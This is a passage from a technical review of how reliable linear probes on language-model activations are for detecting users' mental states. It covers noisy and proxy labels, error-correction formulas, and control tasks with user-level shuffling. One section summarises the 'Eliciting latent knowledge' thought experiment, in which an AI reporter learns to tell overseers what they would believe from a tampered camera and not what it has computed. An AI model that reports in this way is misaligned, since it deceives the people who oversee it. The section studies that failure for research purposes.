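Suicidal behaviour is also hard to predict from known risk factors. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research that had followed people over time. No category of risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts or behaviours much better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that period. *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual Facebook posts* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues) puts the AUC of this earlier research at 0.56 to 0.58.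 In a plain-language summary, Franklin and Ribeiro list hopelessness and previous self-injury among the factors that predict only slightly better than guessing.

This means that researchers can't treat a clinician's rating of current suicide risk and a record of a later attempt as interchangeable labels. The studies could still have missed a strong link between a person's state and a later attempt, because they rarely tested several risk factors together and lasted nearly ten years on average, long enough for someone's state at the start to have changed completely.

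### Proxy labels tested on diagnosed patients

Researchers can test the validity of a proxy label by training a classifier on it and then applying the classifier to people with a clinical diagnosis. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) did this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*. They trained three classifiers on Twitter users with proxy labels and a fourth on diagnosed patients. The classifiers used word frequencies and psychological word lists, not activations. For the final test, they applied all four to the same 20 patients and nine healthy volunteers, whose posts had not been used to build any of the classifiers.

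| Label used for training | People with the label | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the patient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Reports a diagnosis on Twitter | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Reports a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Has a clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Cross-validation tests a classifier on held-out parts of the training data, so it measures accuracy against the same kind of label. The classifier trained on followers of the support organisation had the highest AUC in cross-validation but the lowest on the patient test, at 0.20. This is worse than guessing, as the classifier usually rated a healthy volunteer as more likely to be ill than a patient. It identified two of the 20 patients and misclassified five of the nine volunteers as ill.

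The classifier's errors reflect who follows such an account. The followers probably include carers, clinicians and charities as well as people with schizophrenia. The classifier counted words such as "stigma" and "mental health" as evidence of schizophrenia and swearing as evidence against it, so it misclassified a patient who swore a lot.

The psychiatrists agreed well on which of the self-reports they appraised were genuine (kappa 0.81), but the classifier's AUC on the patient test was close to chance. It labelled 15 of the 20 patients as ill, but also eight of the nine volunteers. The self-reports may well have been true, but people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter may write differently from other patients. If so, even correct labels come from an unrepresentative group.

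The labels' share of the drop is uncertain. With only 29 people in the test, a few different predictions would change the AUC considerably. The difference in platforms may also have contributed, because the proxy classifiers were trained on tweets, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues found that average word vectors from the two platforms were similar, but this is a coarse comparison, and only the classifier trained on patients had Facebook posts in its training data. Still, the cross-validation scores did not predict the failure.

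### Random and systematic errors

Label errors are random if everyone has the same chance of receiving a wrong label. They depend on the true state if, for example, doctors miss many depressed people but rarely diagnose anyone who is well. They depend on the text or the group if people in the same state have different chances of receiving a wrong label, depending on what they write or who they are. A probe can learn errors that depend on the text and then score well against those labels by repeating the errors.

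Comparing two raters mainly reveals random errors, because raters who share a bias will agree. To find the other kinds of error, researchers need different evidence, such as interviews with users whose messages seemed untroubled, or a comparison of diagnosis rates between people with good and poor access to care. The table lists plausible examples for each source of labels. Most real datasets will contain a mixture of these errors.

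| Label source | Random | Dependent on the true state | Dependent on the text or the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who interviews the person | A question comes up in one interview but not in another | Depression goes unrecorded when the patient also has PTSD | Clinicians at one site diagnose depression more readily than those at another |
| Expert who reads only the posts | A borderline post gets "low" one day and "moderate" the next | People at risk who hide it are rated "no risk" | An early alarming post outweighs a later retraction |
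| Crowd worker who reads only the posts | A hurried worker picks the wrong level | Moderate risk often becomes "severe" | Dramatic wording raises the rating |
| Self-report or followed account | A joke passes as a diagnosis | People who are ill but don't disclose it count as healthy | Carers who write about the illness count as ill |
| Diagnosis in a medical record | Someone enters the wrong code | Doctors miss depression more often than they diagnose it wrongly | People with poor access to care have fewer diagnoses |
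| Recorded suicide attempt | An accidental injury gets a self-injury code | People at high risk who make no attempt count as safe | An explicit message brings help that prevents the attempt |

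## What does a probe learn when some of its labels are wrong?

A probe trained on imperfect labels can be more accurate than the labels, or it can learn their mistakes. Which happens depends more on why the labels are wrong than on how many are wrong. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes random errors, errors that depend on the true state, and errors that depend on the text.

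### Random flips

Suppose that a label has two possible values and that each label has the same chance, e, of being wrong. A probe that is right about the state with probability a will match the label when both are right and also when both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

When e is 0.2, the labels are right about 80% of users. A probe that is right about 90% of users will then match 74% of the labels, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The probe is more accurate than its labels, but its 74% score makes it look less accurate. Even a perfect probe would score only 80%.

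The same formula applies to the two hypothetical clinicians who each diagnose 75% of patients correctly and agree with each other on 62.5% of them. A probe that matches the first clinician's diagnosis for 70% of patients agrees with that clinician more often than the second clinician does. If the probe's mistakes are independent of the first clinician's, its predictions are correct for 90% of patients.

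To estimate a probe's true accuracy from its measured accuracy m, a researcher can rearrange the formula:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

An accurate estimate requires an accurate value of e, the fraction of labels that are wrong. A measured accuracy of 74% implies a true accuracy of 80% if a tenth of the labels are wrong, 90% if a fifth are, and 98% if a quarter are. Small test sets add uncertainty. With 100 test users, a score of 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If e is 0.2, dividing by 1 − 2e = 0.6 widens the margin to 14 points around the estimate of 90%, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 76% upwards.

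The formula can also test whether the errors are random. If they are, no probe can match more than 1 − e of the labels, except by luck. Suppose a careful second assessment finds that 20% of the labels are wrong, but a probe matches 88% of the labels on a large test set. That is above the 80% limit, so the errors can't all be random, and the probe must have learned to reproduce some of them.

A probe can be more accurate than its labels because training averages over many of them. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) analyse a simple linear classifier whose weight vector is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). A wrong label adds its input with the wrong sign. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the expected weight vector is 1 − 2e times as long as it would be with correct labels,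 but it points in the same direction.

A probe needs more examples when some of its labels are wrong. In the bounds that Das and colleagues derive, the number of examples, n, appears only in the product n(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With a fifth of the labels wrong, 1,000 examples are equivalent to roughly 360 correctly labelled ones, and with two fifths wrong, to about 40. These bounds hold when a linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, which is unlikely to be true of depression.

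In that setting, a classifier's predictions on its own training data can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. A researcher can then train a second classifier on those predictions. In one simulation with well-separated classes, this raised accuracy on new examples from 89% to 97.67%. When the classes were close together, the second round of training did not help.

### Errors that depend on the true state

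Medical records need two error rates, because missed depression is more common than mistaken diagnoses. Let α be the chance that a user who is not depressed has the label "depressed", and β the chance that a depressed user does not have it. If these chances are the same for everyone in the same state, then for a user who wrote text x:

P(label = 1 | x) = α + (1 − α − β) P(state = 1 | x)

The formula adds the two ways a user can get the label. A depressed user gets it with probability 1 − β, and a user who is not depressed gets it with probability α.

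Suppose 5% of users without depression are wrongly given the depression label (α = 0.05) and 40% of users with depression don't get it (β = 0.4). A user whose text implies a 50% chance of depression then has a 32.5% chance of being labeled, and one whose text implies a 90% chance has a 54.5% chance. The label probabilities span a narrower range than the true probabilities, but they rise with them as long as α + β is below 1. A probe that estimates the label probabilities well therefore ranks users correctly by their chance of depression, even though some of its training labels are wrong. When α + β equals 1, the label carries no information, and above 1 the ranking reverses.

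The threshold does change. A true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a label probability of (1 + α − β)/2, which is 0.325 here. If a researcher keeps the usual cutoff of 0.5, the probe will output "depressed" only for users whose true probability is above about 0.82. It will miss everyone between 0.5 and 0.82, even though it ranks them correctly. With random flips, α and β are equal, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

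To correct the threshold, a researcher needs to know α and β. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen et al., 2015) shows that, under some assumptions, both can be estimated from the range of the label probabilities. The lowest value is α, for a user who is certainly not depressed, and the highest is 1 − β, for one who certainly is. In the example, a well-calibrated probe's outputs would range from 0.05 to 0.60. This only works if some texts leave no doubt about the user's state. If no message implies more than an 80% chance of depression, the highest output will be 0.49, and the researcher will conclude that doctors miss 51% of depressed people instead of 40%.

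Wrong labels also lower the measured AUC. Let r₁ be the share of users with the label who are not depressed, and r₀ the share of users without it who are. The AUC compares a random user with the label to a random user without it. With probability (1 − r₁)(1 − r₀) both labels are right, and with probability r₁r₀ both are wrong, so that the correct order counts as a mistake. In the remaining pairs, both users are in the same state and the probe has an even chance of ordering them as the labels do. Combining these gives the formula of Menon and colleagues, in a slightly rearranged form:

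measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − r₁ − r₀) × (true AUC − 0.5)

The shares r₁ and r₀ depend on how common the condition is, as well as on α and β. The table keeps α at 0.05 and β at 0.4 and varies only the share of users who are depressed.

| Share of users who are depressed | Users with the label who are not depressed (r₁) | Users without the label who are depressed (r₀) | Measured AUC if the true AUC is 0.90 | Measured AUC of a perfect probe |
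|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 15% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 43% | 4% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 |

If 2% of users have the condition and the doctors wrongly diagnose one healthy person in 20, most users labeled as having the condition don't have it. A probe that detects the condition perfectly then scores little better than guessing against these labels. A low AUC against labels for a rare condition is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack information about it.

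With enough test data, measured AUC still ranks probes in the same order as true AUC. Menon and colleagues show that the same is true of balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes. They also give evidence that AUC and balanced error are essentially the only measures that do this when the noise rates are unknown.

Ordinary accuracy can rank two probes in the wrong order when some labels are wrong. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users are depressed, with α and β as before. Probe A detects 90% of the depressed users and correctly classifies 80% of the others, so its true accuracy is 83%. Probe B detects only 50% of the depressed users but correctly classifies 90% of the others, so its true accuracy is 78%. Measured against the labels, A scores 71.3% and B scores 75.2%. A researcher who chose by measured accuracy would pick the worse probe, because A's detections of depressed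 people whom the doctors missed are counted as errors.

### Small datasets and many weights

These results apply when there is plenty of data and the probe can match the label probabilities. Real probes often have more weights than training examples, so they can fit the wrong labels along with the right ones.

Training tends to fit the correct labels first. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a linear classifier trained on two clusters of points, when there are slightly fewer dimensions than examples. Early in training, the classifier learns the true difference between the clusters, and its accuracy improves even on mislabelled examples. Later it memorises all the wrong labels.

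Each example's influence on training depends on y − p, the gap between its label and the probe's output. At the start, p is near 0.5 for every example, so all examples have about the same influence and the correct majority outweighs the wrong labels. Suppose the probe later outputs 0.95 for 100 depressed users, 20 of whom are wrongly labeled as not depressed. The 80 correct labels then have a combined influence of 80 × 0.05 = 4, while the 20 wrong ones have 20 × 0.95 = 19. If the activations have enough dimensions, the probe can fit the 20 wrong labels using dimensions unrelated to depression.

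In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes to sort images into ten classes, using features from fixed image networks and 5,000 training images. With correct labels, a probe on the 1,280 features of one network, EfficientNet-B0, was 88.8% accurate. When they replaced 40% of the training labels with wrong ones, its accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell to 49.0%.

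Most of the lost accuracy was recoverable. Wang and Zhang restricted the probe to about 60 principal components, the directions along which the features vary most, and accuracy rose to 85.0%. The first 40 components contained nearly 99% of the measured differences between classes, so the probe had mainly used the discarded directions to fit wrong labels. Stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, worked slightly better: a probe that used all the features reached 85.9% when the penalty was tuned on 1,000 correctly labelled images.

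The study used image networks and artificial random errors, so the size of the effect may differ for language models. Researchers studying mental states rarely have 1,000 correct labels for tuning. If the label errors are random, researchers can tune on noisy labels instead, because measured accuracy still rises with true accuracy. They will need more examples, because the measured differences between settings are multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels.

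A more elaborate probe may not help either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets using activations from Gemma 2 9B, and flipped from 0% to 50% of the training labels. They compared ordinary logistic probes with probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. They expected these features to help in difficult conditions such as label noise, but found no meaningful improvement at any noise level.

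Even with unlimited data, random flips can mislead a linear probe that can't match the noisy label probabilities. An example adapted from Long and Servedio (2010), *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, needs only two activations per user. Half the users are distressed, and their activations are as follows:

| Share of distressed users | First activation | Second activation | Probe's total after 20% random flips |
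|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Users who are not distressed have the same activations with the signs reversed. The first activation is positive for every distressed user and negative for everyone else, so a probe can classify every user correctly from that sign alone. A logistic probe trained on correct labels learns to do this.

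If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, the weights with the lowest average loss are about 1.64 and 2.60. The total for the middle group is then slightly negative, so the probe wrongly outputs "not distressed" for them. It also wrongly outputs "distressed" for their mirror images, and in total it misclassifies half of all users.

With correct labels, the probe could make the first weight as large as necessary. With wrong labels, a very large weight would cause huge losses for the mislabelled users at (1, 0), so the probe relies on the second activation instead. That improves the fit for the third group but worsens it for the middle one. Long and Servedio designed their example to be as damaging as possible, and it isn't clear how often a language model's activations are structured this way.

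### Errors that depend on the text

More data and better tuning can overcome many of the problems caused by random label errors. They don't help when the errors are predictable from the text, because a probe can learn those errors as easily as anything else.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 users are distressed. Of these, 180 say so in their messages, and a rater who reads the messages labels those users "distressed". The other 120 hide it, so the rater labels them "not distressed", along with the 700 users who are fine. The labels are correct for 880 users. Assume also that the activations contain subtler signs of distress, such as changes in how people write, which would allow a probe to identify all 300. The table compares that probe with one that detects only explicit statements of distress.

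| | Detects explicit statements | Detects distress |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the labels | 100% | 88% |
| Accuracy about the state | 88% | 100% |
| AUC against the labels | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| AUC for the state | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Distressed users found | 60% | 100% |

The first probe looks perfect but misses 40% of the distressed users. The second looks worse because it correctly flags the 120 distressed users whom the rater missed, and each counts as a false alarm. Training will favour the first probe, and so will a held-out test with labels from the same rater. AUC won't reveal the problem either, because the first probe detects statements and so ranks those 120 users no higher than people who are fine.

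Researchers could not detect this problem from the error rates alone. The rater misses 40% of distressed users and never gives the label to anyone else, so α is 0 and β is 0.4. A doctor who missed a random 40% of distressed users would have the same error rates, but a probe trained on that doctor's labels could still learn to find all 300. Each distressed user would have a 60% chance of the label whatever they wrote, so nothing in the text would distinguish those the doctor missed. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find out who the missed users are and what they wrote.

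A larger dataset would make the result look more certain without correcting it. With 100,000 users in the same proportions, the first probe would still match every label and miss 12,000 distressed people. Zhu and colleagues prove a more general result. The noisy labels contain no usable signal about the right answer for texts whose more likely label differs from their more likely state. If such texts make up a share ε of the data and there are two classes, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, however many examples it has.

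In the example, ε is 12% and the limit is 6%. A method could reach 6% only if it had information identifying the texts with wrong labels and guessed at random on them. Ordinary training, which ignores possible label errors, ends up at 12%. Zhu and colleagues show that ordinary training is nearly the best option in this worst-case sense, so a better algorithm is unlikely to make up for the missing information.

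Errors that depend on the text aren't always so damaging. Suppose people who write quietly about their distress are labeled "distressed" 60% of the time, and people who write openly about it 95% of the time. "Distressed" is still the more likely label for both groups, so a probe with a cutoff of 0.5 can classify both correctly. But it will rank quiet users too low. A quiet user who is almost certainly distressed may rank below an open user whose state is less certain, which matters if a service has time to contact only the users at the top of the list.

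An error that depends on the user's group has the same effect if the text reveals the group. If people in areas with few doctors are less likely to have a diagnosis, and their messages mention long drives to a clinic, a probe can learn to lower its output for anyone who mentions such a drive.

Kantamneni and colleagues found what may be a case of this in CoLA, a standard dataset of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When three large language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. In an earlier check, native English speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues then trained three classifiers on the original labels: a logistic probe on the activations, a probe on 128 features from a sparse autoencoder, and a classifier that used only one such feature, which is active on ungrammatical text.

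All three had about the same accuracy on held-out sentences when judged by the models' votes, and so did the original labels. But on sentences where the votes and the labels disagreed, the single feature matched the votes most often and the logistic probe least often. The logistic probe had the most freedom to fit the labels, and it apparently learned the most about the pattern of errors in them. Random errors wouldn't have this effect on held-out sentences, because there would be no pattern to learn. However, the votes are not a perfect standard, and some of the disputed sentences may be borderline.

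The usual ways of cleaning labels can fail for the same reason. Das and colleagues recommend retraining only on examples where the classifier's prediction matches the given label, since these labels are more likely to be right. This removes many mistakes when the errors are random. But in the example of the 1,000 users, the predictions of the probe that detects explicit statements match every label, so the method would remove none of the 120 mistakes.

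### Predicting the labeller

A probe that reproduces a rater's mistakes has learned to predict the rater's answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for much more capable systems. In its thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might have tampered with the camera, so people can't always tell from the video whether the diamond is safe. People therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions using the AI's internal computations, with human answers as the training labels.

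Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters that this training might produce. A "direct translator" converts what the AI has computed into an answer, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would answer. If the AI's computations represent the tampering, the translator will answer that the diamond is gone and the simulator will answer that it is safe. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge the video correctly. When people make systematic mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better, so training favours it.

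A probe is a small reporter, trained on a clinician's rating instead of a human's answer. For the cheerful woman whom the clinician rated "not depressed", the translator is a probe that tracks the model's belief, and the simulator is a probe that tracks the clinician's rating habits. A linear probe is too simple to reproduce a clinician's reasoning, but it may be able to reproduce a simple habit, such as rating anyone who mentions poor sleep as depressed. Christiano and colleagues also point out that an AI good at prediction already needs a model of how people behave, which a reporter could reuse. A language model trained on human writing may similarly represent how a reader would judge a message, and a linear probe could detect that representation.

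They think mistakes in the labels are the easier part of the problem to solve. They suggest, among other things, penalising the reporter only when a person is confident that its answer is wrong, and rechecking the few examples that influence training most. For clinician labels, the first suggestion would mean leaving out borderline ratings. That would reduce the damage from arbitrary judgements but not from confident mistakes, and the clinician may have been confident about the cheerful woman.

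Their greater concern is that perfect labels might not be enough. If people judged every training example correctly, the translator and the simulator would fit the labels equally well, and training could produce either. The two would give different answers only later, on cases that people get wrong. A clinical dataset that includes only clear-cut cases has the same weakness.

When the model is wrong about a user's state, as it is about the contented playwright, training on the correct label moves the probe away from what the model believes. Labels from better clinicians would therefore improve a probe of the user's state, but they wouldn't turn it into a probe of the model's beliefs.

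The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to recognise a human simulator by checking whether a second model can use the reporter's activations to predict what people will do. A linear probe has no activations of its own, but researchers can check whether its output predicts the rater's labels among users in the same state. Among the 300 distressed users, the probe that detects explicit statements outputs "distressed" for exactly the 180 whom the rater labelled distressed, while the probe that detects distress gives the same output for all 300. The check requires independent evidence of who is distressed, but only for a sample of users, such as those who agree to a careful interview, regardless of what their messages look like.

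## What do control tasks and selectivity rule out?

A probe that has memorised which label belongs to which word or person can match its labels without having learned anything general about user states or raters. Held-out accuracy reveals this only when the words or people in the test set are new. A control task measures memorisation directly by giving the probe arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorising.

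### One random label per word

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they applied it to part-of-speech tagging. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict which of 45 tags, such as "singular noun", applied to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they randomly assigned one tag to each distinct word, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb.

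Grammar is no help with these labels. The probe has to recognise from the activations that the word is "dog", and it must have learned the random tag for "dog" during training. For words that never appeared in training, it can only guess. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which pass the activations through one or two intermediate layers and can therefore learn more complicated rules.

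| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One intermediate layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two intermediate layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One intermediate layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the multilayer probes can also learn more than 92% of a random assignment. Their 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. Reducing the intermediate layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point and made the probe much worse at memorising the random assignment. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of a probe during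 training, did not have this effect.

The probes also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected signs of a plural and of a proper noun separately, then combined them itself. A probe for age that combines separate mentions of homework and bedtime would be doing the same thing.

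### A coin flip for every interview

A probe for user states can have much less training data per weight than a probe for parts of speech. The part-of-speech data contained about 950,000 training words, or roughly 20 for each weight of the linear probe. If a researcher has 200 clinical interviews, each with one label and represented by a vector of 5,120 numbers, the probe has about 26 weights per interview.

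A linear probe with 5,120 weights and a bias can fit any labels on 200 training examples, because fitting them means solving 200 equations of the form w·h + b = target with 5,121 unknowns. Unless some of the activation vectors are combinations of others, a solution exists even if the labels are assigned by coin flip.

The researcher could calculate selectivity without running the obvious control, which is to label each interview by coin flip. A probe trained on 160 interviews with these labels would reach 100% accuracy in training but about 50% on the other 40, because nothing in the training data is related to a new interview's coin flip. Selectivity would therefore be the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus about 50 points.

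*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested whether probes could predict from the activations for two country names whether the countries share a border. The control task used randomly permuted answers. Across six models, accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 on the real task and from 0.49 to 0.52 on the control task. Because control accuracy varied so little, the selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 add almost no information to the real-task accuracies.

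Shuffling labels in this way is still useful as a significance test. With 40 test interviews, coin-flip labels would give an accuracy between about 35% and 65% in most repetitions, so a real score of 62% would not be convincing. But shuffling does not measure memorising. Hewitt and Liang's control does, because a word such as "dog" has the same random tag in the training and test sentences. A control for user states would also need to attach its random labels to something that appears in both the training and test data, which in many datasets is the user.

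### One random label per user

Suppose a dataset contains 40 users with ten conversations each, and 20 users have the label "depressed". To build a control, a researcher shuffles the 40 labels among the users, gives all ten of a user's conversations that user's new label, and trains and tests a probe the same way as on the real labels. Because some shuffles will resemble the real labels by chance, the researcher repeats this many times and averages the results.

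If each user's conversations are split evenly between the training and test sets, the probe can do well on the shuffled labels by identifying users. A user may mention the same dog, job or sister in every conversation, or always write in lower case, and the probe can learn to associate these details with that user's label, such as "depressed". A control accuracy of 90% would show that identifying users is enough to score 90% on this dataset, whether or not the activations contain any sign of depression.

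Clinical researchers use the same control for sensor data. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) applied it to smartphone voice recordings from 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, with at least 100 recordings from each person. They divided the recordings at random between training and test sets. When they shuffled the diagnoses among the 22 people, the classifier's AUC was typically about 0.95. The AUC with the real diagnoses was in the middle of the range for shuffled diagnoses, so the classifier had learned little except to recognise voices.

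In a screen-tapping task, the AUC with the real diagnoses was higher than nearly all the AUCs with shuffled diagnoses, which suggests that the classifier had also learned something about the disease. The shuffled AUCs were lower in larger groups, of up to 290 people, because it is harder to tell more people apart. The larger groups also included people with fewer recordings each, which may have helped lower the shuffled AUCs.

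Shuffling the records individually would have hidden all this. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes both kinds of shuffle and notes that a record-by-record shuffle breaks the labels' link to the person as well as to the disease. Each interview then gets a random label, regardless of who was interviewed.

The remedy is to split by user, so that all of a person's conversations are in either the training set or the test set. The shuffled label of a new user can't be learned from other users, so control accuracy falls to chance. Selectivity then equals accuracy above chance again, but this time because the probe can't gain accuracy by recognising people. M. A. Little, in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, summarises another argument for this split, which is that a diagnostic tool will in practice be used on people it has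 no earlier data about.

Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, show how much the split can matter. They recorded 1,600 movements by 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic children reaching for a bottle, and trained classifiers to predict whether a child was autistic.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Group, each child's movements in both training and test sets | 100% |
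| Identity of the child, with the same split | 100% |
| Group, split by child | 75% |
| Group, split by child for the final test but not for choosing settings | 58% |

The 58% in the last row was not significantly better than chance. The researchers had chosen the classifier's settings by testing on children who were also in the training data, which favoured settings that helped it recognise individual children. A researcher who tunes a probe's regularisation therefore needs to split the data by user at that stage too.

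The study also shows that low selectivity doesn't prove that a signal is absent. When each child's movements appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy for the real groups was not significantly different from accuracy for shuffled ones. Recognising the children was enough for a near-perfect score, so a real difference between the groups could barely raise it. When the researchers split the data by child, accuracy was 75% for the real groups and about 50% for shuffled ones. A user-level control can therefore reveal that a published accuracy is inflated, but measuring the remaining signal requires retraining the probe on data split by user.

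Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that 28 of 62 diagnostic studies in an earlier review had split repeated measurements into training and test sets without regard to the person. Neither those studies nor the ones by Chaibub Neto and colleagues and Cavallo and colleagues used language-model activations, and the effect may be larger or smaller there.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues' control assumes that each person has a single label. But a user who is depressed in March may be well by June, so a single label would be wrong for some of that user's conversations. They suggest restricted shuffles as a solution but leave the details to future work. One option is to shuffle labels only among each user's own conversations. If eight of a user's ten conversations are labeled "depressed", eight still are after the shuffle, but not necessarily the same eight. A probe that relies only on how often each user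 is depressed would do equally well on the real and shuffled labels.

### Keeping one variable and shuffling the rest

The same idea works for any variable that might explain a probe's accuracy, such as the topic, the interviewer or the length of a conversation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used two such controls in a study of how models reason. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems step by step and saved the activation vectors for each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each saved vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the vector "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

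Linear probes predicted these labels with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen across 25 tasks, on questions not in the training data. But vectors from early in the reasoning were more likely to be "recovering" than later ones. A probe could therefore have used information in a vector about its position in the reasoning to predict the usual label for that position.

For the *origin control*, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each position one random label, so every vector from the 30th token might be labeled "recovering". This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and a probe can solve it only by identifying the position. For the *within-position control*, they shuffled the real labels among vectors from the same position. Each position kept its true share of "recovering" vectors, so a probe could still improve its predictions by identifying the position,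 but not by using anything else about the vector.

Subtracting the published selectivities from the AUCs gives the scores on the two controls:

| Model and task | AUC, real labels | AUC, origin control | AUC, within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average of 25 tasks | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Qwen, average of 25 tasks | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen, tracking three shuffled objects | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
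| Llama, multistep arithmetic | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

In the task with shuffled objects, a probe could identify the position fairly well (0.71), but position barely predicted the real label (0.53), so it can't explain the probe's accuracy. In multistep arithmetic, position alone gave an AUC of 0.70. The probe's AUC of 0.88 is well above that, but comparing it with 0.5 would overstate the result. The within-position control is more relevant for interpreting a probe's score because it uses the real relationship between the variable and the label.

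For user states, the interviewer is a likely source of the same problem. Suppose one interviewer saw 100 hospital patients, 80 of whom are labeled "depressed", and another saw 100 volunteers, 20 of whom are. The transcripts contain the interviewers' questions, so a probe can learn to tell the interviewers apart. It will be 80% accurate if it outputs "depressed" for everyone the first interviewer saw and "not depressed" for everyone else. Splitting the data by user doesn't prevent this, since both interviewers appear in the training and test sets.

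If the researcher shuffles the labels separately among each interviewer's interviewees, a probe trained on the shuffled labels will still score about 80%. An accuracy of 84% on the real labels is then only four points above the control, although it is 34 points above a coin flip. The researcher can also calculate the AUC separately for each interviewer's interviews, so that recognising the interviewer doesn't help the probe.

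Researchers can only control for a few variables at once. Four interviewers, five topics and three ranges of length make 60 combinations, so 200 interviews would leave about three in each. Shuffling the labels within a group of three often changes nothing. Some of these variables may also be signs of the user state. If depressed people give shorter answers, controlling for length will treat a symptom as a confound and make the probe look worse than it is.

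### Selectivity also depends on the activations

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. But the probe needs to recognise the word, and some activations make this easier than others. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the same control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A linear probe's accuracy on the random tags was 48.8% with the trained model and 35.8% with the random-weight copy. A multilayer probe's accuracy was 69.6% with the trained model and 45.7% with the copy.

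Li and colleagues also tested a method that has no separate probe. They trained a short sequence of vectors, placed before the text, to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. Two checks on this method point to opposite conclusions. It had the worst selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random copy of GPT-2, its accuracy on the real tags was 13.1%, barely better than always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learned the least by itself of the three.

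Comparisons between layers or models are therefore hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode there. Similarly, with the user-level control and a split by conversation, a probe on a newer chatbot might be less selective than one on an older chatbot because the newer one's activations make individual users easier to recognise. This could happen even if the newer chatbot represents depression just as well.

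### Is a weaker probe better?

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this is a mistake if the aim is to find out how much information the activations contain. They define that amount as the mutual information between the label and the activations:

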